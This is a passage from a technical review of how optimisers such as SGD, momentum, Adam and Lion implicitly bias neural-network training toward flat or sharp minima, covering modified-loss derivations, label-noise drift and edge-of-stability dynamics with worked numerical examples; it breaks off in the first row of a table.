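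The formula could explain why Keskar and colleagues found sharper minima with large batches. Small batches strengthen the penalty along the whole training path, so training can arrive at a different part of the same valley without having to escape from a narrow basin.

Γ/B applies when each batch is a random sample, and other ways of choosing batches can change the disagreement a great deal. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* compares four ways of cutting a large graph into batches and finds that their disagreement at the start of training differs by orders of magnitude. Choosing nodes at random gave the least disagreement and the best test accuracy on three large graphs, so a stronger implicit penalty is not always an advantage. The disagreement term disappears if training sums the gradients of all the batches before making one update, since this is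 full-batch descent on the average batch loss.

The derivation is weak because it neglects a term of order (mh)³, which is small only if the number of batches per epoch, m, times the learning rate, h, is small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. Their main experiments used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, or about 1,560 batches per epoch. At the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy, 1/64, mh is about 24, and even at the small rate of 1/512 that they used for comparison, it is about 3. Strictly, the approximation requires mh times the curvature to be small. This can hold along most directions in a network's loss, which are nearly flat, but it fails along the few steep ones. Smith and colleagues also found that an explicit version of the penalty reproduces much of the benefit of a large learning rate, which is experimental evidence for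 the formula in a range where the theorem gives no guarantee.

Since m = N/B, where N is the number of examples, mh = N(h/B). The approximation therefore gets worse as the dataset grows, but not as batches shrink if the learning rate shrinks in proportion. Language models often see most of their training data only once, so m is the number of steps in the whole run, and mh could be small only if training hardly moved the parameters. A short block of steps is easier to analyse, because Rosca and Deisenroth's formula requires only that h times the length of the block be small.

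### Momentum

In gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum, each step uses a weighted sum of all gradients so far, with weight βᵏ on the gradient from k steps ago. After many steps the weights approach a total of 1/(1 − β), so if the gradient stays constant, the effective learning rate is h/(1 − β). For the common choice β = 0.9, this is ten times h.

The gradient does not stay constant, and Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, calculate what the old gradients contribute. They replace the algorithm with one that uses only the current parameters, plus a correction for the lost memory. Going back k steps means going back uphill, to about θ + k(h/(1 − β))∇E. The gradient there was larger by k(h/(1 − β))H∇E. Since the sum of kβᵏ over all k is β/(1 − β)², the whole step is

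−(h/(1 − β)) · (∇E + (hβ/(1 − β)²)H∇E)

This is an ordinary gradient descent step at the effective learning rate, on the loss E + (hβ/(2(1 − β)²))‖∇E‖². Converting the steps into a flow adds the usual quarter of the effective learning rate. If η = h/(1 − β), the total is

Ẽ = E + (η/4) · ((1 + β)/(1 − β)) · ‖∇E‖²

With β = 0.9, the penalty is 19 times as strong as in gradient descent without momentum at the same effective learning rate. Both parts of the penalty have the same sign because using old gradients and taking finite steps each carry the parameters further than gradient flow would.

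We can use a parabola with curvature 1 to check the penalty's effect. With β = 0.9 and h = 0.001, the effective learning rate is 0.01, and once the momentum has built up, the distance to the minimum shrinks by 1.11% per step. The flow predicts 1.00% without the penalty and 1.09% with it.

Momentum also changes the balance between the two parts of the minibatch penalty. Cattaneo and Shigida find that, averaged over batch orders, memory adds hβ/(2(1 − β)²) times the squared full gradient and hβ/(2(1 − β²)) times the expected squared disagreement. For β = 0.9 these coefficients are 45h and about 2.4h. The first is larger because the slope that all batches share builds up in a running average over many steps, while differences between batches partly cancel.

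### RMSProp and Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients, with decay rate β₁, and another of its recent squared gradients, with decay rate β₂. Each step moves the parameter by h times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A small constant ε under the root prevents division by zero. RMSProp is Adam without the first average (β₁ = 0). If a parameter's gradient hardly changes, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about h per step however steep the loss is.

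Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the first-order correction for both methods. For full-batch training with gradients much larger than √ε, the modified loss is

Ẽ = E + h · (β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) · ‖∇E‖₁

where ‖∇E‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The flow divides each component of ∇Ẽ by the size of the same component of ∇E.

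The two fractions are the average ages, in steps, of the gradients in the two running averages. At the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, they are 9 and 999. When training moves into a region with shallower slopes, the average of gradients still includes steeper ones from 9 steps back, which lengthens the step, as in ordinary momentum. The average of squared gradients includes much steeper ones from 999 steps back, which shortens the step because this average is in the denominator. The second effect is far larger, so Adam slows down when it enters shallow regions and speeds up when it enters steep ones. Cattaneo and colleagues call this anti-regularisation. The finite step size has no further effect, because a parameter that moves at constant speed has no slowdown to overshoot.

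| Setting | β₁ | β₂ | Coefficient of ‖∇E‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 0 | 0.99 | −99h |
| Adam, default | 0.9 | 0.999 | −990h |
| Adam, common for language models | 0.9 | 0.95 | −10h |
| Adam, equal decay rates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Adam, reversed | 0.95 | 0.9 | +10h |

Each norm corresponds to a different measure of sharpness. The loss can rise by about r‖∇E‖₁ if every parameter may shift by up to r, and by about r‖∇E‖ if the total length of the shift is limited to r. Adam with its default settings therefore works against flatness in the first sense. Both expressions describe the slope of the loss along the training path, not the curvature where training ends.

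The sign also depends on ε. When gradients are much smaller than √ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, including its positive penalty on ‖∇E‖². In the general formula of Cattaneo and colleagues, at the default decay rates, a parameter's coefficient is positive only when its gradient is below about a tenth of √ε, which is about 10⁻⁵ for ε = 10⁻⁸. A parameter's gradient may become that small late in training or never.

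In a two-parameter model like abx, Cattaneo and colleagues found, as predicted, that raising β₁ moved Adam's path towards points with a smaller ‖∇E‖₁ and raising β₂ moved it away. A larger learning rate strengthened whichever effect the decay rates produced. In full-batch runs on CIFAR-10, the norm depended on β₁ and β₂ in the same way, and test accuracy was lower where the norm was larger. They also trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits for 100 epochs and found that Adam's weights stayed close to the corrected approximation, but this was with β₂ = 0.95.

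At β₂ = 0.999 the approximation is much harder to justify. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes only slightly over the algorithm's memory, which is about 1,000 steps here. With h = 0.001, a parameter can move by about 1 over that many steps, a large change for a typical network weight. Cattaneo and colleagues add that the constant in their error bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero. They also avoided settings in which the loss spikes, since no smooth flow can follow such a run. The coefficient of −990h is therefore better read as giving the sign and rough ranking of the effect than as a measurement of its strength.

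Dividing by an average of squared gradients produces the negative term, so a method that controls its step size in another way can avoid it. Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, moves each parameter by h and uses only the sign of an averaged gradient to choose the direction. A slightly outdated average usually has the same sign as the current gradient, so memory makes almost no difference, and the correction that Cattaneo and Shigida calculate is close to zero. They suggest that this may partly explain why Lion has generalised better than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on several tasks. The argument is weakest for parameters whose gradients are near zero, because a small lag can flip their sign.

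### Minibatch noise in Adam

The formula for Adam above applies to full-batch training, but language models are trained on minibatches. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) account for minibatch noise in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. They remove the memory as before, average over random batch orders and expand the result in powers of the difference between minibatch and full gradients. This gives the full-batch term plus five noise terms. They neglect two of the five because their coefficients are small, and argue informally that a third has no consistent sign. The remaining two act on roughly the same norm as the full-batch term.

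The effect of β₁ and β₂ depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale Γ/‖∇E‖², the batch size at which the noise in a minibatch gradient is as large as the gradient itself. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ strengthens the bias against flatness if the batch is much larger than twice the noise scale, and shifts the bias back towards flatness if it is much smaller than that. With β₂ fixed at 0.999, raising β₁ favours flatness for large batches and works against it for small ones, and the effect reverses near the noise scale. The usual choice of a β₂ much closer to 1 than β₁ therefore suits small batches, while similar values of β₁ and β₂ are better for large ones.

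Cattaneo and Shigida tested the prediction on a language model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating data. They varied β₂ at one small and one large batch size and measured how far the loss could rise when every weight shifted slightly. As predicted, the effect of β₂ reversed between the two batch sizes. A small model trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted showed a similar reversal in validation loss.

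The theory supports the direction of this effect better than the batch size at which it switches. To get a single threshold, Cattaneo and Shigida replace the noise level of each parameter with an overall average. They also keep only the first noise terms in the expansion, an approximation that is most accurate when the noise is small compared with the gradient. At the predicted switch for β₂, the squared noise is half the squared gradient, and it is larger for smaller batches. They accept that the result is not quantitatively reliable for very small batches. Their propositions also cover only whether the coefficient rises or falls with β₂, so a rising coefficient may still be negative.

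### Corrections that no loss can describe

In all these cases the correction is, at least on average, the gradient of some function, possibly rescaled for each parameter. This is special to training on one loss. For a general update θ + hv(θ), the first-order correction to the flow is −(h/2)Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of v. For gradient descent, v = −∇E, so J = −H is symmetric, which makes the correction a gradient.

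The symmetry fails when two networks train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces artificial data and the other tries to tell them from real data. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, derive the corrections for such games. A small game of the type they use has one parameter per player. The first player adjusts p to reduce 0.05p² − pq, and the second adjusts q to reduce pq. Under gradient flow, p changes at the rate −0.1p + q and q at the rate −p. The corrections for simultaneous steps are

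for p: (h/2)(0.99p + 0.1q)

for q: (h/2)(q − 0.1p)

If these were the two slopes of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to q would equal the derivative of the second with respect to p. The derivatives are 0.05h and −0.05h, so no such function exists.

The correction also changes where training ends. The flow spirals in toward the equilibrium at p = q = 0, getting about 1% closer in the time of one step when h = 0.2. Simultaneous gradient descent instead spirals out by about 1% per step. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new value, the steps spiral in again. Rosca and colleagues report the same contrast between simultaneous and alternating steps in a similar game at the same learning rate. With a single loss, the first-order correction cannot turn a minimum into an unstable point.

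In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the negative of the other's, each player still has a modified loss. It penalises large gradients with respect to the player's own parameters and rewards large gradients with respect to the opponent's. In other games, such a loss may not exist. Rosca and Deisenroth construct one for each player by freezing the opponent's gradient at its value before the step, but this loss changes at every step, so it cannot give a fixed ranking of solutions.

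Updating parts of a model in turn, instead of simultaneously, changes the modified loss even when the parts share one original loss. Rosca and colleagues show that if training updates the first half of a network and then the second half, both with learning rate h, the modified loss for the second half contains −(h/4) times the squared gradient norm with respect to the first half's parameters. In a test on handwritten digits, alternating updates led to larger gradients and less stable training than simultaneous ones.

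### Predicting the bias of a training run

Predicting the bias of a particular run requires the exact update rule, including settings that users often leave at their defaults. Changing Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 reduces the full-batch coefficient about a hundredfold, and making β₁ larger than β₂ reverses its sign. Cattaneo and Shigida find that weight decay in AdamW interacts with memory to produce a further term. The prediction also requires the batch size and how training assigns examples to batches. If training adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, the relevant batch is the combined one.

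Those settings are known before training starts, but the formulas also contain quantities that must be measured during training. The noise scale determines the direction of β₂'s effect, and the size of each gradient relative to √ε determines whether Adam behaves like momentum. Both can change during a run, as does the learning rate under most schedules. Measuring only at the end is not enough, because the bias acts throughout training.

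The analyst would then have to check that the correction is small compared with the gradient it modifies and that the learning rate is well below the value at which training becomes unstable. Smith and colleagues warn that the series used to derive the modified loss does not converge when training is close to instability. They leave open how much of the benefit of small-batch training comes from the oscillations that occur there.

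## Theory: whether noise leads to flat or sharp minima

The modified losses describe training while the error is still falling. Once a model fits every training example, training stops unless something keeps the batch gradients noisy. If the noise lasts, the parameters drift slowly along the manifold of minima, which can change the final sharpness far more than the approach to the manifold did.

### How noise moves parameters along a valley

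Label noise is the easiest kind of noise to analyse. At every step, the training algorithm adds a fresh random number ε to the correct answer before computing the gradient. In the model f(x) = abx with x = y = 1, let ε be +σ or −σ with equal probability. At a minimum, where ab = 1, the residual is ε instead of zero, so a step changes a by hbε and b by haε. This change is perpendicular to the valley of minima and averages to zero, and later steps move the parameters back toward the valley.

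The noise still has a lasting effect because each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − h²r², which shrinks it whether the residual r is positive or negative. With label noise, r² averages at least σ², so the imbalance keeps shrinking and training ends near the flattest minimum, where a = b.

For example, gradient descent without label noise stays at the minimum (2, 0.5), where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4.25. With label noise, starting from the same point with h = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance halves every 220 to 250 steps, and after 1,000 steps the eigenvalue is about 2.01, close to the lowest possible value of 2. Finite steps without noise barely lowered the eigenvalue at this learning rate. The drift is still slow, and the number of steps it needs grows as 1/h². At h = 0.05, the imbalance takes about 1,000 steps to halve.

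Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, explain the same effect for any number of parameters. Near a minimum, the noise gives the parameters a random displacement ξ that averages to zero. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

Hξ + ½∇³E[ξ, ξ]

The first term averages to zero, but the second does not. The second term is the gradient of ½ξᵀHξ, the loss that the displacement adds, taken with ξ held fixed. It therefore pushes the parameters along the manifold towards places where the same displacement adds less loss.

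Label noise pushes the parameters harder in sharper directions, but the loss gradient also pulls them back harder there. For small h these effects cancel, so the displacement has the same variance, hσ²/2B, in every curved direction, where B is the batch size. This displacement raises the average loss by (hσ²/4B) times the Hessian trace, so the drift lowers the trace. The minibatch modified loss gives the same penalty if we put label noise into its disagreement term.

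### The label-noise theorems

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general theorem of this kind. It concerns the squared norm of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over the training examples, which at zero training error equals the Hessian trace up to a constant. They prove that a solution with zero training error attracts SGD with label noise if and only if it locally minimises this quantity within the manifold. The proof assumes squared loss, independent bounded noise of constant variance, and a network whose first three derivatives are bounded.

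In some models, a lower trace also means a simpler function. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The test error stayed high without noise, but with noise it fell to zero over a time that grew as 1/h². They also fitted small ReLU networks to 12 data points with one-dimensional inputs. With label noise, the networks came close to joining the points with straight segments, while without it they learned more complicated curves that depended on the initial weights.

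The drift requires at least two trainable layers. With only one, the gradient of the output does not depend on the parameters, so no solution has a lower trace than another. For example, label noise does not cause the two-input linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to drift toward any particular minimum.

The analysis of Blanc and colleagues follows training only over distances of order h^0.4, which Damian and colleagues point out is too short to affect a model's predictions. Their own theorem covers longer distances and larger learning rates. It shows that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of E + (hσ²/B)R, where

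R = −(1/2h) tr log(1 − hH/2)

An eigenvalue λ contributes about λ/4 to R when hλ is small. It contributes 1.39 times λ/4 at hλ = 1 and about 2.6 times λ/4 at hλ = 1.8, so large learning rates penalise the steepest directions disproportionately. In the model abx, the same effect makes the imbalance halve in 220 steps when the eigenvalue is high and 250 when it is low.

The theorem assumes a smooth network, a start close to a solution that nearly fits the data, and a learning rate below 2/λ by a fixed margin, where λ is the largest curvature the network can have at a solution. It also excludes regions where the loss is extremely flat. Even then, it guarantees only that training passes near an approximate stationary point, which may not be the flattest minimum on the manifold.

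Following the whole drift requires tracking about 1/h² steps. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) credits the first analysis over that many steps to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021). The 2021 analysis assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and that h is very small. To remove the fast movement across the valley, it tracks the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. This leaves a slow drift and random motion along the surface. Under label noise, the random motion vanishes and the drift steadily lowers the trace.

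With other kinds of noise, the drift lowers a weighted sum of curvatures, with weights determined by the noise. These weights change as the parameters move, so the drift may not reduce any single measure of sharpness. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary minibatch SGD does not drift at all if it starts at a minimum that fits every example, even if that minimum is a poor one.

These results therefore apply to ordinary training only if it has a source of lasting noise. Blanc and colleagues observe that label noise is equivalent to replacing each training example with two copies, one with a label slightly too high and one with a label slightly too low. No model can fit both copies, so they suggest that any dataset that is hard to fit might produce a similar drift, though they do not prove it. Text is a plausible example, since many sentences can continue in more than one way.

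### Which minima are unstable

Sharp minima can also be unstable even when the noise vanishes there. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of full-batch gradient descent with step size h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − hλ, so the parameters move away if λ exceeds 2/h. With minibatches, the limit also depends on how the curvature varies across examples.

Suppose each batch contains one of n examples. If every example contributes equally to the curvature, each step is the same as a full-batch step, and the limit on λ is still 2/h. If one example contributes all the curvature, steps on that example multiply the distance by 1 − hnλ and the other steps leave it unchanged, so the average squared distance grows when λ exceeds 2/(nh). With h = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 20 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

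Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, turn this into a bound on sharpness. They use the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a model that fits its data under squared loss, they argue that gradient noise has two properties. Its variance is roughly proportional to the loss, and it concentrates in the directions of high curvature. They summarise both in an alignment factor μ, which equals 1 if the covariance of the noise is exactly 2E times the Hessian. After one step, the average loss is then at least

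(h²μ/B)‖H‖² × the loss before the step

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. If the factor in front exceeds 1, the average loss grows exponentially, so SGD can stay near a minimum only if ‖H‖ ≤ √(B/μ)/h.

For example, suppose the Hessian at a minimum has 100 eigenvalues of 10, and h = 0.1. Full-batch gradient descent can stay there because every eigenvalue is below 2/h = 20. But the Hessian's Frobenius norm is 100, so if μ = 1, SGD will leave unless each batch contains at least 100 examples.

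To test this, Wu and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent until they nearly converged, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The loss rose steeply within ten steps in every model they examined, including large image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Keskar and colleagues' account of small-batch training lacks this instability as a mechanism. But the analysis covers only the neighbourhood of the minimum, so it does not predict where the parameters settle afterwards.

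The bound was close to the measured sharpness in some of the larger networks, and closer for small batches than for large ones. Its weak point is μ, because for ordinary networks Wu and colleagues can only measure it. They prove that μ is at least 1 for linear networks with unlimited data, and give weaker guarantees for a class of models with random features. Stability also sets only an upper limit on sharpness, and does not push SGD toward flatter minima below that limit.

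The n-example calculation also shows that two minima with the same Hessian can differ in stability. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, study this using a measure they call coherence, which is high when different examples produce curvature in the same directions. In a two-layer ReLU network, a solution that memorises each example in a separate neuron has low coherence, while one that uses the same features for many examples has high coherence and remains stable at larger learning rates. They also find that adding random noise to the weights does not change which minima are unstable but makes SGD leave the unstable ones faster. On this account, SGD avoids sharpness that comes from a few examples more than it avoids sharpness in general.

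### Adam near the minima

Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of its average squared gradient. Near a minimum with label noise, the average squared gradient of parameter i is proportional to Hᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adam therefore takes smaller steps in parameters with high curvature, which changes the drift. Li and colleagues prove that Adam's drift stops only where the sum of the √Hᵢᵢ, rather than the trace (the sum of the Hᵢᵢ), is stationary along the manifold.

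The two sums can rank minima differently. If one minimum has diagonal entries 4 and 4 and another has 9 and 0, the first has the lower trace, 8 against 9, but the second has the lower sum of square roots, 3 against 4. Adam's measure favours solutions whose curvature is concentrated in few parameters.

Whether this helps depends on the task. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model with label noise to find 10,000 unknown weights, only 50 of which were nonzero. Adam's test error dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined gradually as they added data. In a second experiment, they used linear networks of two and five layers to recover a low-rank matrix. Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD, but a higher trace and a higher test error.

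The full-batch correction for Adam at its default settings works against flatness. This does not contradict the new result, because the correction describes a shorter stretch of training without noise, while the drift takes about 1/h² steps and depends on noise. Li and colleagues assume that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to h², so Adam averages squared gradients over on the order of 1/h² steps. At h = 0.001 that is about a million steps, while the default β₂ of 0.999 averages over about 1,000. Their theory also leaves out weight decay, which most language-model training uses.

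### A model in which noise leads to sharp minima

The label-noise theorems concern models with a single output. Xu and colleagues show that with several outputs, noise can make training drift towards sharper minima. They study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input x by matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_D in turn. The target outputs are Vx plus random noise, where V is a fixed matrix known as the teacher. Any weights whose product is V minimise the average loss, and some of these minima are arbitrarily sharp, as measured by the trace of the Hessian.

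Xu and colleagues start from the minibatch modified loss. As h goes to zero, the lowest points of this loss lie at the points on the manifold of minima where the average squared batch gradient, which they call the gradient fluctuation, is smallest. At a minimum, this fluctuation comes entirely from noise in the labels, since the model is otherwise correct.

The smallest interesting case has two layers, two inputs and two outputs. Let V be the identity matrix, so that each output should copy one input, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1. The noise in the two outputs is independent, with variances v₁ and v₂. It is enough to consider diagonal matrices, in which hidden unit i has an outgoing weight pᵢ and an incoming weight 1/pᵢ. For batches of one example, each unit contributes

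to the trace: 2pᵢ² + 2/pᵢ²

to the fluctuation: 2vᵢpᵢ² + (v₁ + v₂)/pᵢ²

If v₁ = v₂, the fluctuation is the trace multiplied by the noise variance, so both are smallest at p₁ = p₂ = 1, where the trace is 8. If the variances differ, the fluctuation is smallest where pᵢ⁴ = (v₁ + v₂)/(2vᵢ). For v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.01, this gives p₁² = 0.71 and p₂² = 7.11, and the trace is 18.7. The general formula in Xu and colleagues' main theorem gives the same values.

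| Noise variances | Trace at the selected minimum | Trace at the flattest minimum | Fluctuation at the selected minimum | Fluctuation at the flattest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 18.7 | 8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 145.7 | 8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The largest eigenvalue behaves the same way. For variances of 1 and 0.01, it is 8.5 at the selected minimum and 2 at the flattest.

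This happens because of the second hidden unit. Noise in the first output disturbs the outgoing weights of both hidden units in proportion to how active each unit is, so making the second unit less active reduces the fluctuation. Its outgoing weight then has to grow to keep the output correct, but this adds little fluctuation because the second output is almost free of noise. The larger weight does add curvature, because a small change to the incoming weight now has a large effect on the output.

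We can confirm the direction of the drift without the modified loss. To leading order in h, one SGD step at a minimum changes the difference between unit i's squared outgoing and incoming weights by an average of

h²((v₁ + v₂)/pᵢ² − 2vᵢpᵢ²)

This is zero exactly where the fluctuation is smallest. With variances of 1 and 0.01, its value at the flattest minimum is −0.99h² for the first unit and +0.99h² for the second. SGD therefore leaves the flattest minimum and drifts towards a sharper one.

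For networks of any depth, Xu and colleagues prove that the trace at the selected minimum depends on the data and the noise but not on the initial weights. A run that starts with a smaller trace gets sharper during training, and one that starts with a larger trace gets flatter. A change in sharpness during a single run is therefore poor evidence of whether the algorithm is biased toward flat or sharp minima. They also prove that, for a given teacher and inputs, the trace grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance.

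### Tests on nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues first checked the theory on three-layer linear networks. The trace settled at the predicted minimum when the noise was equal, but rose well above it when the noise was unequal. The rise stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, which is evidence that gradient noise caused it.

They then trained small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers to imitate larger networks of the same kind. They also trained a two-layer classifier on handwritten digits. Unequal noise led to sharper solutions in every case, under both squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The effect grew with the ratio of the noise variances and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to runs too short to reach the sharpest minima.

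The results of these experiments go in the predicted direction, but they test the mechanism less cleanly than the linear experiments do. To make the noise unequal, Xu and colleagues lowered it in some outputs and left the others unchanged, which also reduced the total noise. In the linear model only the ratio of the variances affects the result, but in a nonlinear network the total may matter too. Most of the trained networks had only four hidden units and were trained to imitate teacher networks with 100, so they probably could not match their teachers exactly. If so, part of their remaining error was not noise, whereas the theory assumes that all of it is.

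Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may explain why transformers become sharper when they learn to predict text, because some words are much easier to predict than others. This does not follow from the linear model, which uses squared loss, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, the covariance of its single-example gradients under cross-entropy equals the Hessian, however much the words differ in predictability. Under this condition, the label-noise theorems predict that SGD lowers the Hessian's trace. Xu and colleagues' cross-entropy experiments produced sharper solutions, but in the digit experiment they made the noisy labels by adding random numbers and converting the result into probabilities, rather than drawing words or classes at random. Whether the noise in real text favours flat or sharp solutions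 is still an open question.

### What depends on linearity and small steps

The exact value of the trace and its independence from the starting point rely on the deep linear model. Xu and colleagues' more general result is weaker. If the remaining errors are pure noise, independent of the input, the fluctuation lies between the trace times the smallest noise variance and the trace times the largest. (They print the inequality with the two quantities swapped, but that version fails in the example above.) With one output, or equal noise across outputs, the two limits coincide, and reducing the fluctuation also reduces the trace. With very unequal noise, the limits are far apart, so a nonlinear network could drift toward a larger or smaller trace.

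The theory also assumes a very small learning rate, h. It identifies the solution that noise leads to, but not how long training takes to reach it. The drift needs about 1/h² steps, so a real run may end long before then. At larger learning rates, stability limits how sharp the solution can be. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, the selected minimum has a largest eigenvalue of 8.5, so training cannot settle there if h exceeds about 0.23. Xu and colleagues accept that large learning rates might suppress the drift towards sharpness, and that their theory cannot describe the edge of stability, where curvature stays close to the stability limit.

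## Theory and measurement: what happens at large learning rates

Full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable along any direction whose curvature λ exceeds 2/h. At the learning rates people use in practice, full-batch training spends much of its time at this limit. The modified loss and the theory of noise-driven drift both rely mainly on small-step expansions, so neither reliably describes training there. Below, sharpness (S) means the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

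### Why the modified loss fails

On the parabola E = λθ²/2, the modified flow stays close to gradient descent only while hλ is small. The table shows the factor by which one gradient descent step, or a flow over the same time, multiplies θ.

| | hλ = 0.5 | hλ = 1.5 | hλ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent step | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Gradient flow | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Modified flow | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
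| Modified flow with second correction | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

At hλ = 2.5, each step of gradient descent jumps across the minimum and lands further away, while the modified flow predicts that training almost reaches the minimum in a single step. The second correction makes this prediction worse. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that more corrections cannot help, because on a parabola each one only speeds up the approach to the minimum. Once hλ exceeds 1, the full series of corrections diverges.

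They get past this point by replacing the series with the function it comes from, log(1 − hλ)/(hλ), which is still defined, though complex, when hλ exceeds 1. They call the result the principal flow. At hλ = 2.5 the logarithm is log 1.5 + iπ, and following the flow for a time h multiplies θ by exactly −1.5. Halfway, the factor is 1.22i, so the path goes around the minimum through complex values instead of stopping there.

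The principal flow is exact only for quadratic losses. In a small network, it followed gradient descent more closely than the other flows over short stretches, but its error built up when the sharpness was above 2/h. It leaves out all terms with third or higher derivatives of the loss, and the third derivatives keep real training from diverging. On a standard test function with a curved valley, Rosca and colleagues found that restoring one of the omitted terms could make the flow stable again.

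### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness S of networks throughout full-batch training. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At h = 2/600, S rose for most of the run but never reached the limit of 600. At h = 0.01 the limit is 200, and S reached it partway through training. The parameters then oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later.

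On a parabola the oscillation would have grown without end. Here the loss soon started falling again, though unevenly, and S hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of the run. Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise progressive sharpening and the later phase the edge of stability. They found both in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a transformer language model trained on WikiText-2. S rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, S usually dropped at the end of training, as the classifier's predictions became more confident.

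Changing the learning rate partway through training shows that the stability limit, 2/h, stops S from rising further. When h was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, S started to climb at once and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability, now at S = 300.

The limit can have a large effect on sharpness. When a VGG image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with a close numerical approximation of gradient flow, S rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent could stay stable along that path only with h below 0.0009, which would take at least 16,622 steps. At h = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The limit at that learning rate is 12.5, less than a hundredth of the peak under gradient flow. By comparison, finite steps of size 0.3 lowered the final sharpness by only 7% in the model f(x) = abx.

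Large learning rates therefore favour flatness by imposing a ceiling on sharpness, but below that ceiling these networks tend to get sharper as they train. This rise does not by itself show a preference for sharp minima. In the model abx with x = y = 1, training from a = b = 0.1 ends at (1, 1), the flattest minimum, but S still rises from 0.99 to 2 because the starting point is flatter than any minimum. Why deep networks sharpen so much remains unexplained.

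Heavy-ball momentum β raises the ceiling to (2 + 2β)/h, and Cohen and colleagues saw S level off there too. For β = 0.9 the ceiling is 3.8/h. In terms of the effective learning rate η = 10h, this is 38/η, 19 times as high as without momentum at the same η. Momentum also strengthens the gradient penalty in the modified loss by a factor of 19, which favours flatness, but the higher ceiling allows much sharper solutions at the edge of stability.

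### How oscillation lowers sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why training does not diverge, and named the mechanism self-stabilisation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose the parameters are oscillating around a point θ̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from it. The gradient there is

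∇E(θ̄ + xu) = ∇E(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄) + terms of order x³

The second term causes the oscillation, in which x changes sign at every step and grows in size whenever S is above 2/h. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains the gradient of the sharpness. Stepping against it has the same effect as a gradient descent step on S with learning rate hx²/2, so it lowers S. Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, these small reductions add up, while the movements along u cancel. Label noise lowers curvature through the same term, but the displacement comes from random errors instead of an instability.

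The result is a repeating cycle. Progressive sharpening raises S above 2/h, and the oscillation starts to grow. The downward push on S depends on x², so it is negligible while x is small but lowers S quickly once x is large. Once S is below 2/h, the oscillation dies away and sharpening resumes.

The model abx goes through one such cycle. With x = y = 1 and h = 0.5, the ceiling is 4. From a = 2, b = 0.45, gradient flow would end at a minimum with sharpness 4.29, where gradient descent cannot stay. Gradient descent from the same start gives the following values. The last column is the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach if it took over at that step.

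| Step | Residual 1 − ab | Loss | Sharpness of gradient flow's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 4.29 |
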